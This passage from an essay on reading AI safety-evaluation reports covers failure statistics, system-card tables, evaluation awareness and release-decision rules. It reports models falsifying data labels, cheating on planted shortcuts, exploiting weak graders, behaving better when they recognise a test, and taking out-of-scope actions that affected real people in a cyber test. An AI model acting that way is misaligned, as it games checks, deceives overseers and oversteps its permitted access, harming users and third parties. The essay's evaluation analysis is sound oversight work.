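Neither version gave any responses scoring at least 2 on the 5,000 prompts in that category, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of such responses is 0.06% for each version. Because the category makes up nearly all traffic, a rate at that bound would mean 59 such responses per 100,000 messages, almost four times the 15.5 in the first table. The company therefore cannot claim that severe failures became less common overall.

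Reviewers who did not know which version wrote each response read all 480 self-harm responses that the grader scored at least 2. They confirmed 105 of the 120 from the old version and 312 of the 360 from the new one, so the grader was about equally reliable on both. They also read 500 other responses from each version and found no severe failures, though up to 0.6% of such responses could still be failures that the grader missed. The report ends with the results on hard prompts (14% scored at least 2 before and 11% after), unnecessary refusals (2.1% before and 2.0% after) and any changes to the plan, with their dates.

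A long report like this gives a company more results to choose from when it writes the summary, which is all many people will read. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions that the model received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as its predecessor. It leaves out the increase in flags for searching for credentials, which OpenAI discloses in the full system card. A fixed format makes this kind of selection easier to spot, especially if the summary has to give the largest deterioration next to the average. A single figure agreed in advance is harder to spin, but it doesn't prevent selection either, because someone still has to choose its weights and severity threshold.

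### What a small team can leave out

The full evaluation takes about 125,000 responses, including the repeat run of the old version. Most of them come from sampling each sensitive prompt 50 times. A small team could take 5 responses per sensitive prompt and one per hard prompt, for a total of about 24,000. The interval for the change in self-harm would widen only from about ±1.1 points to ±1.3, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 300 prompts. The number of flagged self-harm responses to read would fall from 480 to about 48.

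The company should cut the quantile plot first, because with five responses per prompt, each prompt's estimated failure probability can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, which is too coarse for a plot. It can cut the hard prompts next, although the report would then provide little evidence about how the chatbot behaves under pressure. The company has already saved money by fine-tuning only once, so its results apply to this one model and not to the effects of fine-tuning on tutoring data in general.

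Once the responses exist, reporting category counts, severity thresholds and the number of trials behind each zero count takes almost no extra work. Reading the most severe flagged responses takes time, but it should be the last step to cut, because without it a reader cannot tell a dangerous change from a grading error.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a company that calls a model "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. How much of this claim readers can check depends on what the company publishes about those tests.

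The GPT-6 Astra card's section on internal coding tasks comes close to the format above. OpenAI had both the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the final turn of each of 54,218 past tasks in a simulated workspace. A monitor then scored the severity of any misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. A score of 3 means behavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

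| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |

Readers can compute their own statistics from the counts. If we treat the two sets of flags as independent, the 95% interval for the drop in severe flags is about 30% to 69%. A paired test would give a p-value of about 0.0002 even in the least favorable case, where no task led to a severe flag for both models.

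OpenAI also checked whether the new model behaved better because it recognized the test. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In the tasks where neither model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

Elsewhere in the card, a less informative table covers seven kinds of misaligned outcome in simulated workplaces, with and without instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation. The instructions lowered Astra's overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. Data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from 0.0% to 0.3%. The table has no task counts or intervals, so readers can't tell whether these two small increases are real.

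A rate of zero should also be reported with the number of trials. In a test with a planted opportunity to cheat, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not prove Astra would respect every limit, but its description of the test omits the number of runs, which a reader would need to calculate an upper bound on Astra's rate of such attacks.

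Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in the same card, does report the counts. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.015% on the rate in those conditions. Apollo still does not consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned.

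The card also gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For images, it reports that a drop in the hate score is not statistically significant. An interval would also show how large a drop the test could have missed. The GPT-5.6 card is more useful in one respect, because it includes OpenAI's forecast of failures per 100,000 messages in real use.

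Anthropic has disclosed a case in which overall results stayed similar but a rare, serious category got worse. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reports that the models generally respond much like earlier ones to prompts about its usage policy and user wellbeing, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says new instructions in its chat product largely fixed these regressions, but developers who use the models without those instructions would not benefit. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic summarizes results across usage policy, wellbeing, child safety and bias as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. Readers would have to compare the results for each category to see whether improvements in some offset declines in others.

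Anthropic also runs automated behavioral audits, in which models test another model in many situations and judge the transcripts. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, one part of the audit used tools that examine the model's internal state. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on several traits, and Anthropic reported the share scoring 6 or higher. That share is more informative than a mean, because a mean of 4 could come from every transcript scoring 4 or from a third scoring 10 and the rest scoring 1.

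One of these traits was whether recognizing a test influenced a substantive choice, and 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher on it, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this leaves out how recognizing the test changes the model's behavior, which is more important. The direction of that change is hard to guess. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one both changed its results substantially, in opposite directions.

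An overall audit score can also give little information about one dangerous situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (95% interval about 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. The setting may be rare, but anyone planning to use the model in it needs this rate more than an average over other scenarios.

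Once customers and regulators compare models on a published table of results by category, developers have a strong reason to train for those categories and neglect everything else. The table could then improve every year while unlisted failures continued, and readers would trust it more than a vague average. Anthropic's blackmail test is an example of how this can happen, since training on similar scenarios improved the test result but not the results of broader audits.

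A newer model shows tentative signs of a similar gap. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the test environments, which had planted shortcuts. It cheated in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. In one environment, adding one line saying that the test measured agent behavior cut its cheating from 34% to 7%. The experiments took only a couple of days and do not show that Anthropic trained the model on such tests.

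Developers can partly address this by publishing the categories and results while keeping the prompts private and replacing some of them each time. OpenAI generated half of Astra's fixed jailbreak prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to create training data, and it built several alignment tests after training had finished. Readers have to trust the developer when prompts are private, so tests by outside bodies with their own prompts are still valuable. These measures would not catch a failure in a category that nobody tests, so a broad search for side effects is still necessary.

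### From a distribution to a decision

Even with a complete report, the developer needs a rule for deciding, based on the two distributions, whether to release a model.

Expected shortfall is the average outcome within the worst stated share of cases. For severity scores and a share α, it is

ES(α) = (1/α) ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − α to 1

In the earlier test of 1,000 prompts with scores from 0 to 100, the mean fell slightly, but expected shortfall rose from 60 to 99 for the worst 1% and from 33 to 37.8 for the worst 10%. Unlike a single quantile, expected shortfall reflects how bad the cases beyond the cutoff are.

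Stochastic dominance compares two versions without choosing one share. When low scores are better, version A dominates version B to the first order if every quantile of A is no higher than the same quantile of B. Anyone who prefers less severe responses should then choose A, however much worse they consider a 3 than a 2. A dominates B to the second order if A's expected shortfall is no higher than B's at any α. At α = 1, expected shortfall is the mean, so A's mean must also be no higher than B's.

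Suppose all of A's responses score 40 for severity, while half of B's score 0 and half score 100. A has second-order dominance over B, because its mean is 40 compared with 50 and its worst cases are much milder, but it lacks first-order dominance because half of B's responses are less severe than any of A's. Anyone who thinks each extra point of severity matters at least as much as the one before should prefer A.

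These ideas come from economics and finance. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used them to compare language models. They combined eight automatic measures of quality into one score per response, using 5,000 samples, and ranked the models by dominance. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common ranking that counts how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses. It came close to last in every dominance ranking.

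Real distributions often cross, so that neither version dominates. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far a claim of dominance is from being true. For first-order dominance, they square the gap between the two versions at each quantile, add up the squares, and calculate the share of the total that contradicts the claim. In the 1,000-prompt example, the gaps are −1 for 90% of the distribution, +1 for 9% and +39 for 1%. The share contradicting the claim that the new version is better is

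(0.09 × 1² + 0.01 × 39²) / (0.90 × 1² + 0.09 × 1² + 0.01 × 39²) = 0.94

The old version is clearly preferable by this measure, even though the new one has the better mean. Squaring makes the result depend heavily on the largest gaps, so the numerical scale has to be meaningful. The formulas for statistical significance also assume smooth distributions, which a scale from 0 to 3 doesn't provide.

Developers can also compare expected harm, which is a harm-weighted average, or set a worst-category limit, which rejects a version if any category exceeds a fixed failure rate. Suppose the chatbot company counts scores of 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 10 and 100 units of harm, and allows no category to have more than 2% of responses scoring at least 2. The rules then disagree about the fine-tuned version:

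| Rule | Before | After | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 messages | 669 | 327 | New |
| Units of harm per 100,000 messages | 1,044 | 708 | New |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of messages | 0.69 | 0.34 | New |
| Expected shortfall, worst 3 messages in 100,000 | 2.77 | 2.89 | Old |
| First- or second-order dominance | – | – | Neither |
| Highest category rate (limit 2%) | 1.5% | 2.4% | Old |

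(Expected shortfall uses the severity scores from 0 to 3. All rows except the first and last assume that the "everything else" category has no failures scoring 2 or more.)

The worst 1% of messages includes every failure, and most failures are mild, so expected shortfall at that level follows the average. Expected shortfall shows the rise in the most severe failures only when it covers a much smaller share of messages.

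Supporters of the harm-weighted average would say that the category limit gives the wrong answer here. It would block an update that cuts total harm by a third because of a problem in 0.2% of messages. They would argue that the people harmed by the other failures matter too, and that if severe failures are especially bad, the harm weights can reflect that.

That argument holds if the weights and failure rates are correct, but both are hard to estimate. The new version has lower expected harm only if a score of 3 counts as less than about 1,000 units, and few people could say with confidence whether it should be 100 or 2,000. A single response with a score of 3 among the 5,000 prompts in "everything else" would add about 1,970 units per 100,000 messages, more than the total for either version. The harm-weighted average is therefore at least as sensitive to rare events as the tail estimates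 it is supposed to replace. Publishing the counts lets readers apply their own weights.

The company could also repair the chatbot's behavior on prompts like the 18 that caused the problem, test it again on new prompts and then release it, keeping most of the benefit. It would not have seen this option from the harm-weighted average alone. A reasonable policy is to set limits for the most serious categories and, among the versions that meet them, choose the one with the lowest expected harm.

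Any limit should be set as a number before the results arrive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological risk, but asked what higher result would have counted as reaching it. The rule should also cover uncertainty. The 95% interval for the new chatbot's self-harm rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.5%, so it matters whether the 2% limit applies to the estimate or to the whole interval.

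### A checklist for readers

1. Did both versions answer the same prompts, with the same settings and the same grader?
2. Which weights produced the average, and does the conclusion survive equal weights or weights from real use?
3. How many prompts and failures are behind the smallest category that matters?
4. How many trials are behind each zero, and what upper bound does the rule of three give?
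5. Did severe failures change as a share of all responses, and not only as a share of failures?
6. How many comparisons did the evaluator make, and does the summary mention the worst one?
7. Did people read flagged responses from both versions without knowing which was which?
8. Did the developer train on anything resembling the test?
9. Is there evidence that results on the test match behavior in real use?
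10. What result would have stopped the release, and did the developer decide that beforehand?
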